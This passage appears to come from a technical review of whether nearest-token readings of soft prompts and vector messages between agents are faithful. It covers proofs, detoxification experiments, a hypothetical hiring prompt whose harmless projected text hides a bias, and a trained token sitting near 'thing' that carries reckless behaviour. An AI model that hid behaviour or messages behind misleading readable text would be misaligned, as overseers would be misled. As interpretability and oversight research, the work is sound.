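The experiment also gives little evidence about how often nearest tokens mislead when prompts aren't built to mislead. Each prompt started at an irrelevant text, and a penalty kept it there. Kongsomjit and colleagues cite the work as showing that these projections are "often misleading" and in some cases contradict the task. The first claim infers frequency from prompts built to mislead, and the second goes beyond what the experiment measured.

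### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the target-text experiment on a newer model. Kongsomjit and colleagues trained soft prompts for the same five datasets on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is about ten times the size of GPT-2 Large. But they used the prompts to test their translator and did not train any towards a chosen text.

The closest newer evidence comes from research on making models safer. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) slightly shifted the embeddings of ordinary text prompts to make the model's continuation less toxic. At each step, they added random noise to the embeddings several times, scored the resulting continuations with an outside toxicity classifier, used the scores to estimate which direction would lower the toxicity, and moved the embeddings a small distance in that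 direction. They stopped when the score was low enough, which took about three steps on average in the slowest case. A limit on the cosine kept the shifted embeddings close to the originals.

They tested GPT-2 Large, which Khashabi and colleagues had also used, along with Gemma 2-2B, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B. For every prompt, the nearest tokens of the shifted embeddings were the original tokens, but the output changed a great deal. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share for which GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation in three tries fell from 63.9% to 0.3% after the shift. The continuations also became somewhat less fluent.

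In *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), the same two researchers repeated the approach on five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, and again the nearest tokens never changed. On 2,000 adversarial prompts, the approach cut the number of answers that a moderation system flagged as harmful from 165 to 0 for Qwen3-14B and from 218 to 0 for Llama 3.1-8B. An alternative method that adds random noise to the embeddings and combines the results left 199 flagged answers on the Llama model, so the direction of the shift mattered, not just that the embeddings had moved.

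These results go further than the 2021 experiment because the projection is exact and the models are newer and produce free text. But they fall short of it in a more important way, because the nearest tokens still matched the prompt's request and only the harmfulness of the answer changed. Someone reading those tokens would have identified the topic but misjudged how the model would respond. The researchers also fitted each shift to a single prompt, whereas a soft prompt has to work for a whole dataset.

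Saglam and Kalogerias also tried the opposite attack, making safety-trained models produce harmful text, but did not get meaningfully harmful output. They think that safety training makes nearby inputs lead to refusals too, so small random changes don't reveal a useful search direction. This result is only mildly reassuring, because their method estimates a direction from a few noisy runs, whereas someone with the model's weights can compute the exact gradient, as Khashabi and colleagues did.

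### Searching for prompts that people can read

Waywardness also creates a problem for researchers who want to find good text prompts by training vectors. A natural approach is to look for a vector prompt that performs well on the task and projects to fluent text. Khashabi and colleagues pointed out that a wayward prompt would meet both criteria. The search could therefore end with a fluent sentence unrelated to why the prompt works.

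They made a similar argument about working backwards from a model's output. Suppose someone uses gradients to find an input that makes a question-answering model output "Joe Biden". The search may find vectors that produce the name, but the nearest text need not be a question about him. The researchers still saw a use for gradients under tighter restrictions, such as only letting the search replace one colour word with another.

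*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* has some evidence on the first plan. Patel, Wang and colleagues added a penalty for improbable text to a prompt search for DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2. The penalty made the prompts much more probable as text and lowered one performance score by about 10%. But the more probable prompts were only roughly more interpretable. Even a prompt that people find easy to read would need a separate check that its text is a faithful reading.

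### A harmless text for a biased prompt

Khashabi and colleagues also described a hiring scenario in which a company sells a soft prompt that makes a language model rank résumés by the applicants' qualifications. Intentionally or not, the prompt also disadvantages a minority group. To reassure customers, the company shows them the prompt's projected text, a harmless description of the ranking task. The customers try the prompt on a few résumés and see nothing wrong, because none come from the minority group.

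The researchers did not build such a prompt. Its projected text would truthfully describe most of what the prompt does but omit the bias, whereas the text in their main experiment was unrelated to the task. The tests with true descriptions are therefore the closest match. In those tests, the overlap with the target was 96–100%, and the vectors were still free enough to nearly match the accuracy of prompts without the penalty. Nobody has shown in this set-up that the same freedom is enough to hide a bias against one group while the ranking stays good for everyone else.

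The disguise would take little computing time, since Khashabi and colleagues needed about six minutes on one graphics processor to train and test each prompt. The bias would also be harder to notice than an unrelated task, because the customers' own tests would seem to confirm the projected text. To find the bias, they would have to run the prompt on résumés that differ only in signs of group membership, and they would have no reason to do that if they trusted the text.

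## Why vectors with different effects share a nearest token

Wayward prompts are possible because nearest-token projection maps infinitely many vectors to the same token, and a language model can respond differently to vectors that share a nearest token. Khashabi and colleagues proved a version of the first claim and supported the second with their experiments and an argument about deep networks.

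### One region per token

With Euclidean distance, a vector v gets the name of token k if it is at least as close to k's embedding eₖ as to any other embedding eⱼ. The set of all such vectors is the token's Voronoi cell. Squaring the condition ‖v − eₖ‖ ≤ ‖v − eⱼ‖ and cancelling ‖v‖² from both sides leaves

2v · (eⱼ − eₖ) ≤ ‖eⱼ‖² − ‖eₖ‖²

This is linear in v, so each rival token adds one flat boundary. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument to prove that its token regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two vectors in a region never leaves it. A vector can therefore move between any two points in a region without changing its nearest token. In a soft prompt, every vector can do this independently while the projected text stays the same.

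Khashabi and colleagues' first proposition is that nearest-neighbour projection, under any metric, gives infinitely many vectors to every token. A metric is a distance m that is symmetric, is zero only between a point and itself, and obeys the triangle inequality: a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let r be half the distance from eₖ to the closest other embedding.
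2. Take any vector v whose distance from eₖ is less than r.
3. Every other embedding eⱼ is at least 2r from eₖ, so by the triangle inequality m(v, eⱼ) ≥ m(eₖ, eⱼ) − m(v, eₖ) > 2r − r = r.
4. So v is closer to eₖ than to any other embedding and gets the name of token k.

Every vector in the ball of radius r around eₖ therefore has the same nearest token, and under Euclidean distance the ball contains infinitely many vectors.

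The claim that the proof works for "any metric" is slightly too strong. The discrete metric sets the distance between any two different points to 1, so a ball of radius ½ around an embedding contains only that embedding, and every vector that is not an embedding is equally far from all tokens. A tie-breaking rule could assign all those vectors to one token and leave each of the others with only its own embedding. Nobody would read vectors this way, though, and the proof works for Euclidean distance as long as no two tokens have the same embedding.

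### Opposite vectors with the same name

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, "good" at (1, 0, 0) and "bad" at (−1, 0, 0). The vectors (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0.6, 0, −0.4) are both 0.57 from "good" and 1.65 from "bad", so both read as "good". Cosine similarity and the dot product also match both vectors to "good". Now suppose the model uses only the third coordinate, and labels a film review as positive if that coordinate is above zero and negative if it is below. The first vector then produces a positive label and the second a negative one, even though they share a nearest token. The vector (−0.6, 0, 0.4) reads as "bad" but produces a positive label, like the first vector.

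The vectors (1, 0, 0.01) and (1, 0, −0.01) are each only 0.01 from "good", but the model treats them as opposites, so checking the distance to the nearest token would not reveal the problem. A substitution test would reveal it, because the embedding of "good" has a third coordinate of zero and produces neither label.

The example is extreme because its two tokens do not differ at all in the coordinate that matters. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens that differ in many directions, so training exposes the model to some variation in most of those directions. But the nearest token still shows only which cell a vector is in, not where it is inside the cell.

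### Why infinitely many vectors are not enough

A cell can contain infinitely many vectors, none of which does a given task. The first proposition would still hold for a language model that first rounded every input vector to the nearest token embedding, but all the vectors in a cell would have the same effect, and a soft prompt would work exactly as well as its projected text. Waywardness therefore also requires the model to respond differently to different vectors in the same cell. Khashabi and colleagues treated this as a separate question.

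Real models can respond differently to vectors that share a nearest token. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, replaced a word in a question with a vector on the straight line between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". When they asked Llama 3 whether the thing was red, its answer shifted smoothly from yes to no along the line. The nearest token by Euclidean distance would change only at the midpoint, provided no third token was closer. When they asked for the thing's most common colour, Llama 3 and several other models answered "green", rather than red or yellow, for part of the line.

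This is fairly weak evidence, since some apples are green and the line connects two closely related words. It shows that position matters, but not that a small move can make a model do an unrelated task. The detoxification experiments by Saglam and Kalogerias are stronger evidence, because the model's output changed a great deal while every vector kept its nearest token.

*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* offers two other reasons why soft prompts are hard to read. The first is that token embeddings are sparse, so a trained vector is probably far from the nearest one, and replacing the vector with that embedding loses a lot of information. This may explain many ordinary soft prompts, but not wayward ones, which start at the embeddings of the target text and stay close to them. The second is that a model receives only token embeddings in pretraining, so its output may change abruptly as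 a vector moves between them. Marro and colleagues found that output changes smoothly between related words, though it may be less smooth elsewhere.

### The argument from depth

Khashabi and colleagues, citing two theoretical results, attributed the model's sensitivity to its depth. A soft prompt enters before the first layer, so every layer acts on it, and a deeper network can compute a more complicated function of its input. Even a narrow region of vectors with the same nearest token could therefore contain prompts for many tasks.

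Telgarsky proved a theorem about networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The theorem uses a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the output back into the function doubles the number of peaks. After ten applications, two inputs only 1/1,024 apart can give outputs of 0 and 1. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the theorem, for every sufficiently large L, a network with on the order of L² layers can compute a function built this way exactly, while any network with at most L layers and at most 2ᴸ units is wrong by at least 1/32 on average.

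The theorem concerns specially constructed functions. The other work that Khashabi and colleagues cited is *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016). It points out that such results rely on hand-picked weights, with no evidence that trained networks resemble them. Raghu, Poole and colleagues studied random networks instead. They sent a curve of inputs through the layers, measured its length after each one, and proved that the expected length grows exponentially with depth if the random weights are large enough.

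They also tested trained image classifiers. In one network, adding noise to the first layer's weights cut accuracy by 70 percentage points, while the same amount of noise in the fifth layer cut it by barely 2. Training made the curves grow more, but batch normalisation, a common method of rescaling values inside a network, reduced their length.

These findings make the argument plausible but do not establish it for language models. Raghu and colleagues' proof covers fully connected networks without attention, and their experiments used small image datasets. Transformers also rescale their hidden states by a different method, and this rescaling might limit the growth.

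Sensitivity alone does not explain why soft prompts work, because a soft prompt needs a change that helps on thousands of inputs at once. If every small change scrambled the output, the network would be extremely sensitive, but no prompt would work across a whole dataset. Gradient descent can adjust many numbers to find a helpful change, with 17,920 in a 14-vector prompt for GPT-2 Large. The best evidence that it can succeed is that Khashabi and colleagues' training runs found such prompts. Testing whether depth is the cause would require varying only the number of layers, which their comparison of model sizes did not do.

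### The dot product is not a distance

Khashabi and colleagues proved their proposition for metrics, but their projection chooses the token with the highest dot product, and the dot product is not a metric. A footnote lists non-metric distances among the "unnatural or degenerate edge cases" that the claim excludes. With the dot product, there may be some tokens that no vector projects to. The table gives the results for the vector (0.5, 0.5) in a made-up vocabulary of four tokens.

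| Token | Embedding | Dot product with (0.5, 0.5) | Distance from (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (2, 0) | **1** | 1.58 |
| rain | (0, 2) | **1** | 1.58 |
| stone | (−1, −1) | −1 | 2.12 |
| leaf | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | **0** |

The vector is the embedding of "leaf", yet "tea" and "rain" both score higher. No other vector would make "leaf" win either, because its embedding is a weighted average of the other three:

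leaf = 0.375 × tea + 0.375 × rain + 0.25 × stone

The score of "leaf" is a weighted average of the other tokens' scores, with the same weights for every vector, so it can never exceed the highest of them. It ties for the highest score only at (0, 0), where every score is zero. But with Euclidean distance, "leaf" is the nearest token throughout a region that contains a ball of radius 0.79.

This problem is worse than the one with "salt" in the earlier example. Another token also scored higher than "salt" when the vector was the embedding of "salt" itself, but "salt" scores highest for other vectors, such as (−1, 1).

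Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved the general result in *Stolen Probability*. A token whose embedding lies inside the convex hull of a set of embeddings (the set of all their weighted averages) always scores lower than some token on the hull's edge. Using an approximate method, they found 6,155 words inside the hull in a small language model with 50-dimensional vectors, and 2,064 when the vectors had 200 dimensions.

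The problem seems to be rare in larger models. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test for tokens that can never score highest and found none in seven widely used language models, including a version of GPT-2. They found some in 13 of 143 translation models, mostly rare word fragments. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports none in two other transformer models.

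Under the dot product, infinitely many vectors project to any token that can have the strictly highest score. If a token scores highest for some vector v, it still does after a small enough change to v or after v is multiplied by any positive number. The conclusion of the first proposition therefore probably holds for GPT-2, although Grivas and colleagues apparently did not test the Large model used in the waywardness experiments. If a vocabulary had a token like "leaf", the waywardness hypothesis would be false for every text containing that token, because no vector would project to it except through a tie.

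Mixing the two measures can also cause mistakes. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the cells of hidden states by Euclidean distance, but measures how ambiguous a state is by the gap between its two highest output scores. States deep inside a cell are supposed to have a large gap. If the four embeddings above are also used to compute the output scores, the vector (0.5, 0.5) is a counterexample. It equals the embedding of "leaf", but "tea" and "rain" tie for the highest score there, so the gap is zero.

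### Projections drawn at random

Khashabi and colleagues' second proposition tries to go beyond nearest-neighbour projection. It considers every possible rule for assigning a token to each vector, however arbitrary. If someone draws a rule "uniformly" from all of these, the claim is that every token gets infinitely many vectors with probability 1. The proof uses a vocabulary of two tokens, where a rule is fully described by the set S of vectors that it assigns to the first token:

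1. The probability that S has at most one element is zero.
2. For any larger finite size, the sets of that size have the same cardinality as the sets with one element, meaning that the two collections can be matched one to one. The probability of drawing a set of that size is therefore also zero.
3. The probability that S is finite is a sum of countably many zeros, which is zero. The same argument applies to the second token.

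The third step is correct, but the first two are not sound as stated. "Uniformly at random" has a clear meaning for the faces of a die and for the numbers between 0 and 1, where the probability of an interval is its length. The collection of all sets of vectors has no standard equivalent of length, and the researchers did not define one, so the first step is only an assumption.

The second step fails because equal cardinality does not imply equal probability. Multiplying by ten matches the numbers between 0 and 0.1 one to one with the numbers between 0 and 1, so the two sets have the same cardinality. But a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 falls below 0.1 only 10% of the time.

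Choosing each vector's token independently, with equal probability for all V tokens, repairs the proposition. At any point in an infinite list of different vectors, the chance that none of the next n vectors gets a particular token is (1 − 1/V)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. So with probability 1, infinitely many vectors in the list get that token.

But the repaired version is barely relevant to reading soft prompts. A random rule drawn this way gives neighbouring vectors unrelated names, whereas nearest-token projection is a specific rule. A result that holds with probability 1 for random rules may fail for a specific one, as it does for the dot product in the vocabulary with "leaf". The proposition therefore only weakly supports Khashabi and colleagues' expectation that a broad class of projections would behave similarly.

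A more useful approach is to fix the projection and draw the vectors at random. Eshra and colleagues did this to generate test prompts, drawing points from a standard Gaussian distribution, mapping them into a model's embedding space and taking the nearest tokens. A token's probability is then the share of the distribution that falls in its region. Unlike counting, the same approach could measure waywardness as the share of a token's region in which the vectors make a model do a particular task.

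### Why searches for readable prompts go wrong

The freedom to move within a cell also explains why a search for prompts that are both useful and readable can end in an unrelated text. Khashabi and colleagues wrote the goal of such a search as finding the vectors p that maximise

P(D | p) × P(proj(p))

The first factor is usefulness, the probability that the model answers correctly on dataset D with p in its input. The second is readability, the probability that a language model assigns to the projected text. Readability is constant within a cell, but usefulness depends on the exact vectors, so the search can find a fluent text and then adjust the vectors within its cells until the model does the task.

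Suppose that for every text, some vectors that project to it reach at least 98% of the highest possible usefulness. Then, whatever the task, the winning text must be at least 98% as probable as the most probable text of that length. Its fluency would come from the second factor, and its success from adjustments to the vectors that the text does not reflect. The 98% figure is only an illustration. Usefulness could vary much more between texts than accuracy does, because P(D | p) covers a whole dataset and small differences per example multiply. Searching over probabilities for each word has the same flaw, because a weighted mixture of word embeddings is also a vector.

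One remedy is to measure usefulness on the projected text itself. A method called PEZ does this by projecting the vectors to their nearest tokens at every step, computing the gradient at the projected vectors, and applying it to the original ones. Moving a vector within a cell then doesn't change the loss, but the search becomes harder. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* reports that on BoolQ with a small T5 model, the best ordinary soft prompts reached 62% accuracy, while PEZ reached 38%, the same as with no prompt.

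In their search for more probable prompts, mentioned earlier, the same researchers used RLPrompt, which finds text prompts directly by reinforcement learning. On film reviews, without the reward for probable text, it found the five-token prompt "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", which had 81% accuracy. With the reward, it found "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", and accuracy fell to 71%. Both prompts consist of ordinary tokens, so hidden adjustments to vectors within cells cannot explain why they work. But neither describes the task, so even when a prompt must be real text, the text that works best on a model may mean nothing to a person.

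## Whether ordinary training also produces misleading nearest tokens

Khashabi and colleagues used a penalty to keep their prompts near unrelated text. Their result leaves open whether nearest-token readings are reliable for vectors that nobody has tampered with. Testing this requires vectors trained with no target text.

Sometimes the nearest tokens are gibberish, such as a string of unrelated words from several languages. The reader learns nothing about the vector but can see that the reading has failed. Other times they are plausible but wrong, like the instruction about drawing conclusions that Khashabi and colleagues got from a prompt for sorting news. This failure is more serious for anyone using the readings for oversight, because they have no reason to doubt the text.

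### Soft prompts far from any word

In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language. They concluded that comparing the two directly may be misleading, and warned that attackers could exploit prompts nobody can read.

More recent measurements show a similar separation, though not in every model. The speech vectors in *Are All Models Multimodal?* were far from any token, as were the prompts that Zhang and colleagues trained on five of their six models.

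Zhang and colleagues' prompts would project to gibberish on all six models, because the researchers started the vectors at tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and most vectors were still nearest to their starting token after training.

Some misleading vectors lie close to real tokens, so a reader cannot catch them all by checking the distance. The vectors in the GPT-OSS prompt pointed almost exactly at their starting tokens but had a large effect. *Are All Models Multimodal?* reports another example, in which linear maps carried speech vectors from one language model's input space to another's. Some of the mapped vectors landed about as close to the second model's tokens as real tokens are to each other, but they still could not be decoded.

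### A short instruction that the nearest tokens missed

The written instructions that Zhang and colleagues tried reproduced almost none of their mathematics prompt's effect. The prompt's nearest tokens may therefore have been gibberish because no text could express the prompt well. Maher's experiment in *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) avoids this problem by starting from an instruction in plain English.

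Maher trained a soft prompt of four vectors to make Gemma 3 4B behave as if it had been given the instruction "Be concise." The training minimised the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. The soft prompt closed 97% of the gap between the model with the instruction and the model without it. Its nearest tokens were "London", a Bengali word meaning "of individuals", a Chinese character meaning "to intimidate" and a Korean word meaning "became", all with a cosine similarity of about 0.09.

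Two English words would have described this prompt almost completely, so the nearest-token lookup caused the failure. But the failure was easy to see from the words it returned and their low cosine similarities.

Maher also examined the model's hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks them into features that people can often label. At layer 17, the written instruction activated 532 features, including ones for brevity and short answers. The soft prompt activated only five of these, mostly features for anomalies and noise. The model reached nearly the same behaviour through very different internal states, which may be why the vectors were far from the words. However, this result comes from one prompt on a small model. Maher also found that training the vectors inside a phrase such as "Be ___" made them much easier for the model to describe.

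### A sombrero near "strawberry"

Plausible wrong words are easier to find in models that work with images. In *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2024) trained vectors to represent 40 visual concepts in three models, using eight pictures of each concept. The models were Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images; OWL-v2, which locates objects; and a CLIP-type classifier, which matches images with text.

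Training started at the embedding of an anchor word, and the researchers limited how far a vector v could move from it:

‖v − anchor‖ ≤ δ × (distance from the anchor to its closest other token)

With δ = 0.5, the vector must stay inside the ball used in Khashabi and colleagues' proof, where the anchor is always the nearest token. The experiment used ten anchors and four values of δ for every concept and model, for a total of 4,800 vectors. Performance stopped improving at δ = 0.5. Vectors near unrelated words did about as well as vectors near the concept's own name. In one example, Stable Diffusion drew a vase from a vector whose nearest word was "cat".

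A revised version of the study, *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models* (2025), also tested adding a little random noise to the embedding of an ordinary word. The noise hardly affected how well the models recognised or drew the object. A vector that is near a word by chance will therefore usually act like that word. Training, by contrast, searches for the unusual directions in which a small move has a large effect.

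The researchers traced one such effect through the layers of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, the part that processes the prompt. They had trained a vector near "strawberry" to produce a sombrero. When they used only the early layers, the model drew a strawberry, and the sombrero appeared only once they included the last layers. So the nearest word fairly described what the early layers did with the vector. This fits Khashabi and colleagues' view that depth makes waywardness possible, although it doesn't isolate depth as the cause.

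Like the penalty in the 2021 experiment, the limit on distance makes the misleading reading deliberate. Trabucco and colleagues also trained 1,200 vectors with no limit, which performed no better than the limited ones. They concluded that popular methods of prompt tuning find the same kind of solution. That may be right, but equal performance does not show where the unlimited vectors ended up. The safer conclusion is that vectors perform no worse when kept near an unrelated word, so the training loss does not push them toward a related one.

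### A new token that stayed near "thing"

The clearest case of a plausible wrong word in a language model comes from research on hiding harmful behaviour. Developers sometimes have to train a model on data that mixes useful and harmful examples. One technique, inoculation prompting, puts an instruction such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice." before the harmful examples, so that the model links the behaviour to the instruction and shows it less without it. The weakness is that a user can type the instruction and bring the behaviour back. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the instruction with a new token that users cannot type:

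1. Add a token to a frozen model, with its vectors copied from the word "thing".
2. Train only those vectors, using about a thousand pairs of harmful and harmless answers, so that the token comes to stand for the harmful trait.
3. Freeze the token's vectors and fine-tune the model, with the token as the whole system prompt before each harmful example. Mix in harmless examples without it.
4. Delete the token's vectors before releasing the model.

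The researchers chose "thing" because it was a common word unrelated to the traits, not as a disguise. After training on the sports data, it was still the nearest token on all three models tested, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. The vector had moved far from "thing" on Qwen and Gemma, but on OLMo the cosine was 0.77. OLMo's trained vectors were closer to a vocabulary token than 94–98% of ordinary tokens are to their own nearest neighbours, so checking the distance would have made a reader more confident in the nearest-token reading.

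Yet typing "thing" in place of the new token reproduced almost none of its effect. When the researchers typed "thing" into the fine-tuned OLMo, the answers scored 0.11 lower for danger than the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also measured each model's preference for a reckless answer over a safe one as the difference in log-probability between the two. Across the three models and two tasks, the new token raised this difference by 32 to 72 nats (units of the natural logarithm), while typing "thing" or the letter z changed it by between −5 and +3.

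Africa and Holmes attribute OLMo's result to the fine-tuned model's activations, not to the token's embedding. They recorded the model's hidden states under the new token and under about 1,040 typed system prompts. Then they divided the distance from the token's state to the closest typed state by the usual gap between neighbouring typed states. On OLMo this ratio was 1.3 before fine-tuning and 22.4 after, compared with at most 2.1 for 95% of typed prompts. Before fine-tuning, the token also affected OLMo's preference for reckless answers about as much as any one-word system prompt, including "thing". Fine-tuning made the model respond to a small difference in the input as if it were a very large one.

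The vector did not change during fine-tuning, so a nearest-token reading can be roughly right for one version of a model and badly wrong for the next. The vector's distance from the vocabulary does not help predict when the reading will be wrong, since Africa and Holmes found no link between that distance and how isolated the token's hidden state became.

But "thing" was probably a poor reading even before fine-tuning. With the model still frozen, nearly all the trained tokens let it pick out answers with the harmful trait 93–100% of the time, whereas a word that meant "thing" would presumably have let it do no better than chance. When OLMo was asked what the sports token meant, its most common answers were "entity", "object" and "thing", which matched the nearest-token reading and also left out the danger.

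The starting word did have some influence. When the token started at "dangerous" instead, the typed English instruction partly brought the trait back. On Gemma, the instruction produced misaligned answers 23% of the time, compared with 5.6% when the token started at "thing". This suggests that a vector's neighbourhood affects how the model learns to use it, even if it does not determine the result.

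### Why text of the same length may fall short

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a vector to lose part of its effect when its nearest token replaces it. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that predict coin flips. Their vocabulary has two tokens, heads and tails, so the researchers could test every possible text prompt of a given length.

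They first trained the networks on coins with random biases. An ideal predictor for such coins estimates the chance of heads after n flips, h of them heads, as

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose a prompt should prepare this predictor for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Six flips with no heads give an estimate of 12.5%, and six flips with one head give 25%, so no six-flip prompt gives 20%. Even the closest prompt would leave the predictor's estimate uncertain, and the estimate would keep changing as new flips came in.

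Genewein and colleagues found that the networks predicted this coin almost perfectly when given a soft prompt of six vectors, and less well when given the best of the 64 possible six-flip prompts. The vectors do not have to match either token, so they can put the networks into internal states that no short sequence of flips produces. Soft prompts even made untrained networks predict well.

This matters for nearest-token projection because the projected text always has one token per vector. If a soft prompt outperforms every text of its own length, its projected text must lose some of the effect, whichever measure of distance the reader uses. Longer text may still be good enough, since in the theory a long enough sequence of ordinary tokens is sufficient for any single task covered in pretraining. Soft prompts also have limits. They could not fully adapt the networks to a mixture of two coins,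 one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time.

The result explains why a substitution test might fail, but not why the nearest tokens would be about something else. It also does not explain the "London" prompt, because "Be concise." is no longer than four tokens. The experiments used very small networks with a two-token vocabulary, whereas a language model's vocabulary allows far more texts of any given length.

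### Forcing the vectors to be words

If ordinary training produces unreadable vectors, one option is to require readability during training. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* sets two goals for this. Faithfulness means that the projected text should have the same effect as the vectors. Scrutability means that people should be able to understand the text, which the paper approximates by how probable GPT2-XL finds it. Faithfulness in this sense requires less than a faithful reading does, because a prompt made of real tokens meets it perfectly even if the tokens don't describe the task.

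PEZ, the method that computes its gradients at the projected vectors, aims at faithfulness. Its update rule is

P ← P − α ∇L(proj(P))

where L is the task loss, α is the step size and the gradient is taken at proj(P). The 62% accuracy of the best ordinary soft prompts on BoolQ, against 38% for PEZ, looks like a heavy price for using real tokens. But about 62% of the answers in BoolQ are "yes". A model that always said "yes" would get about 62%, and one that always said "no" would get about 38%. The soft prompt may therefore have taught the small T5 model only to say "yes", in which case the comparison reveals little about what readability costs.

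The projected text of the ordinary prompts fits this explanation. It is mostly gibberish, with many Romanian words and a few brand names, but "yes" appears dozens of times and "no" only rarely. A reader who ignored the rest might have guessed correctly, although the vectors could also have started at label words. PEZ did not produce more natural text overall. GPT2-XL assigned its text a higher probability than the ordinary prompts' projections at 100 tokens, but a lower one at 20 and 5.

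Rewarding probable text reduced accuracy more clearly. With RLPrompt on film reviews, accuracy for fifteen-token prompts fell from 78% to 69%, about as much as for five-token prompts. The longer prompt became "Site" three times, followed by long runs of "Manager" and "State". Repeated words are easy to predict, so they score well as probable text even though they are no easier to understand. When the researchers rewarded only probability, they got "Options" followed by a run of "Info", and accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance on this task. They describe a trade-off between readability and performance. However, the film-review prompts never became readable, so the experiment only measures how much accuracy falls when a poor substitute for readability is rewarded. It is still unknown how much accuracy would fall if the prompts were actually readable.

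### How often each failure occurs without a target text

Gibberish is common. The table lists cases in which nobody trained the vectors towards a chosen text.

| Vectors | Nearest tokens | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 256-vector prompts on six models | Mostly the random starting tokens | Gibberish |
| Conciseness prompt, Gemma 3 4B | "London" and unrelated foreign words | Gibberish |
| Yes/no question prompts, small T5 | Unrelated words, with "yes" repeated | Gibberish with a possible clue |
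| New token for reckless sports advice, three models | "thing" | Plausible wrong word |

These cases do not show how often nearest tokens mislead, because researchers choose which prompts to examine and print. The clusters of related words that Lester and colleagues found are a partial exception to the pattern of misleading nearest tokens.

Plausible wrong readings are much rarer in this evidence, and all are single words. No one appears to have reported an ordinary soft prompt whose nearest tokens formed a fluent sentence about a different task. Such a sentence would be unlikely with randomly chosen starting tokens, since almost all random token sequences are nonsense.

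Ordinary training could be more likely to produce a misleading projection if it started from a written instruction. The lowest share of vectors that Zhang and colleagues found keeping their starting token was 84%. At that rate, about 12 words of a 14-word instruction would still appear in the projection. The share might be lower in practice, because Zhang and colleagues' prompts were much longer, and Khashabi and colleagues' prompts drifted further from their text as the penalty weakened. Still, a company could start a prompt from a harmless description of a hiring task, train it on biased decisions, and get a projection that hides the bias without anyone intending to hide it.

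## What nearest tokens can show about messages between agents

One agent (the sender) usually computes a new vector message for each question, and another (the receiver) uses it to work on that question. A soft prompt, by contrast, is trained once and used many times. Liu sorts vector messages into three main kinds: embeddings, which enter the receiver at its input; hidden states, which come from one of the sender's layers; and KV caches, which hold the keys and values that a model stores at every layer so that later positions can attend to earlier ones.

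Many methods change the vectors between sender and receiver, so a nearest-token reading may describe either the vector the sender produced or the one the receiver used. These two vectors can differ greatly.

### Mixtures of token embeddings

Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, introduced CIPHER, a method for debates between language models. In an ordinary debate, each model writes an answer, reads the others' answers and revises its own. With CIPHER, a model does not pick a next token. It sends the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the probability pᵢ that it gives each token i:

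ē = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_V e_V

Here V is the size of the vocabulary. If the receiver has the same vocabulary but different embeddings, the sender averages the receiver's embeddings instead of its own. Pham and colleagues described the messages as readable because a nearest-neighbour search turns each vector back into a token. Their method also uses this search to end a response, when the nearest token is the end-of-text marker, and to turn the last response into the final answer.

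The search finds the leading token but discards its weight. Suppose the digits "9", "6" and "7" have the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

| Weights on "9", "6", "7" | Cosine with "9" | Distance from "9" | Distance from "6" | Nearest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.997 | 0.12 | 1.30 | "9" |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 | "9" |

The dot product also gives "9" in both cases. In the first mixture the sender gives "9" almost all the probability, while in the second it gives the other digits a combined 60%. Printing the distance from "9" would let a reader see that the second mixture is farther away, but not which other digits have weight. The distance would stay the same if "6" and "7" swapped weights.

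CIPHER is meant to send this lost information. In Pham and colleagues' opening example, a model wrote "9" where the correct digit was "6", which discarded the probability it had given to "6". When they used mixtures only where the model was unsure of the next token, and ordinary tokens elsewhere, accuracy stayed close to that of full CIPHER, but it dropped sharply when they used mixtures only where the model was confident. The benefit therefore comes from the positions where a nearest-token transcript leaves out the most.

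The transcript also gets worse as the temperature rises. Temperature divides the token scores before the softmax. At temperatures near zero, almost all the weight falls on one token, and the reading is almost exact. At high temperatures, the mixture approaches the plain average of the whole vocabulary, and the token nearest to that average means little. CIPHER tended to work best with one debater at a low temperature and the other at a higher one. Pham and colleagues took the final answer from the low-temperature debater, partly so that people could read it.

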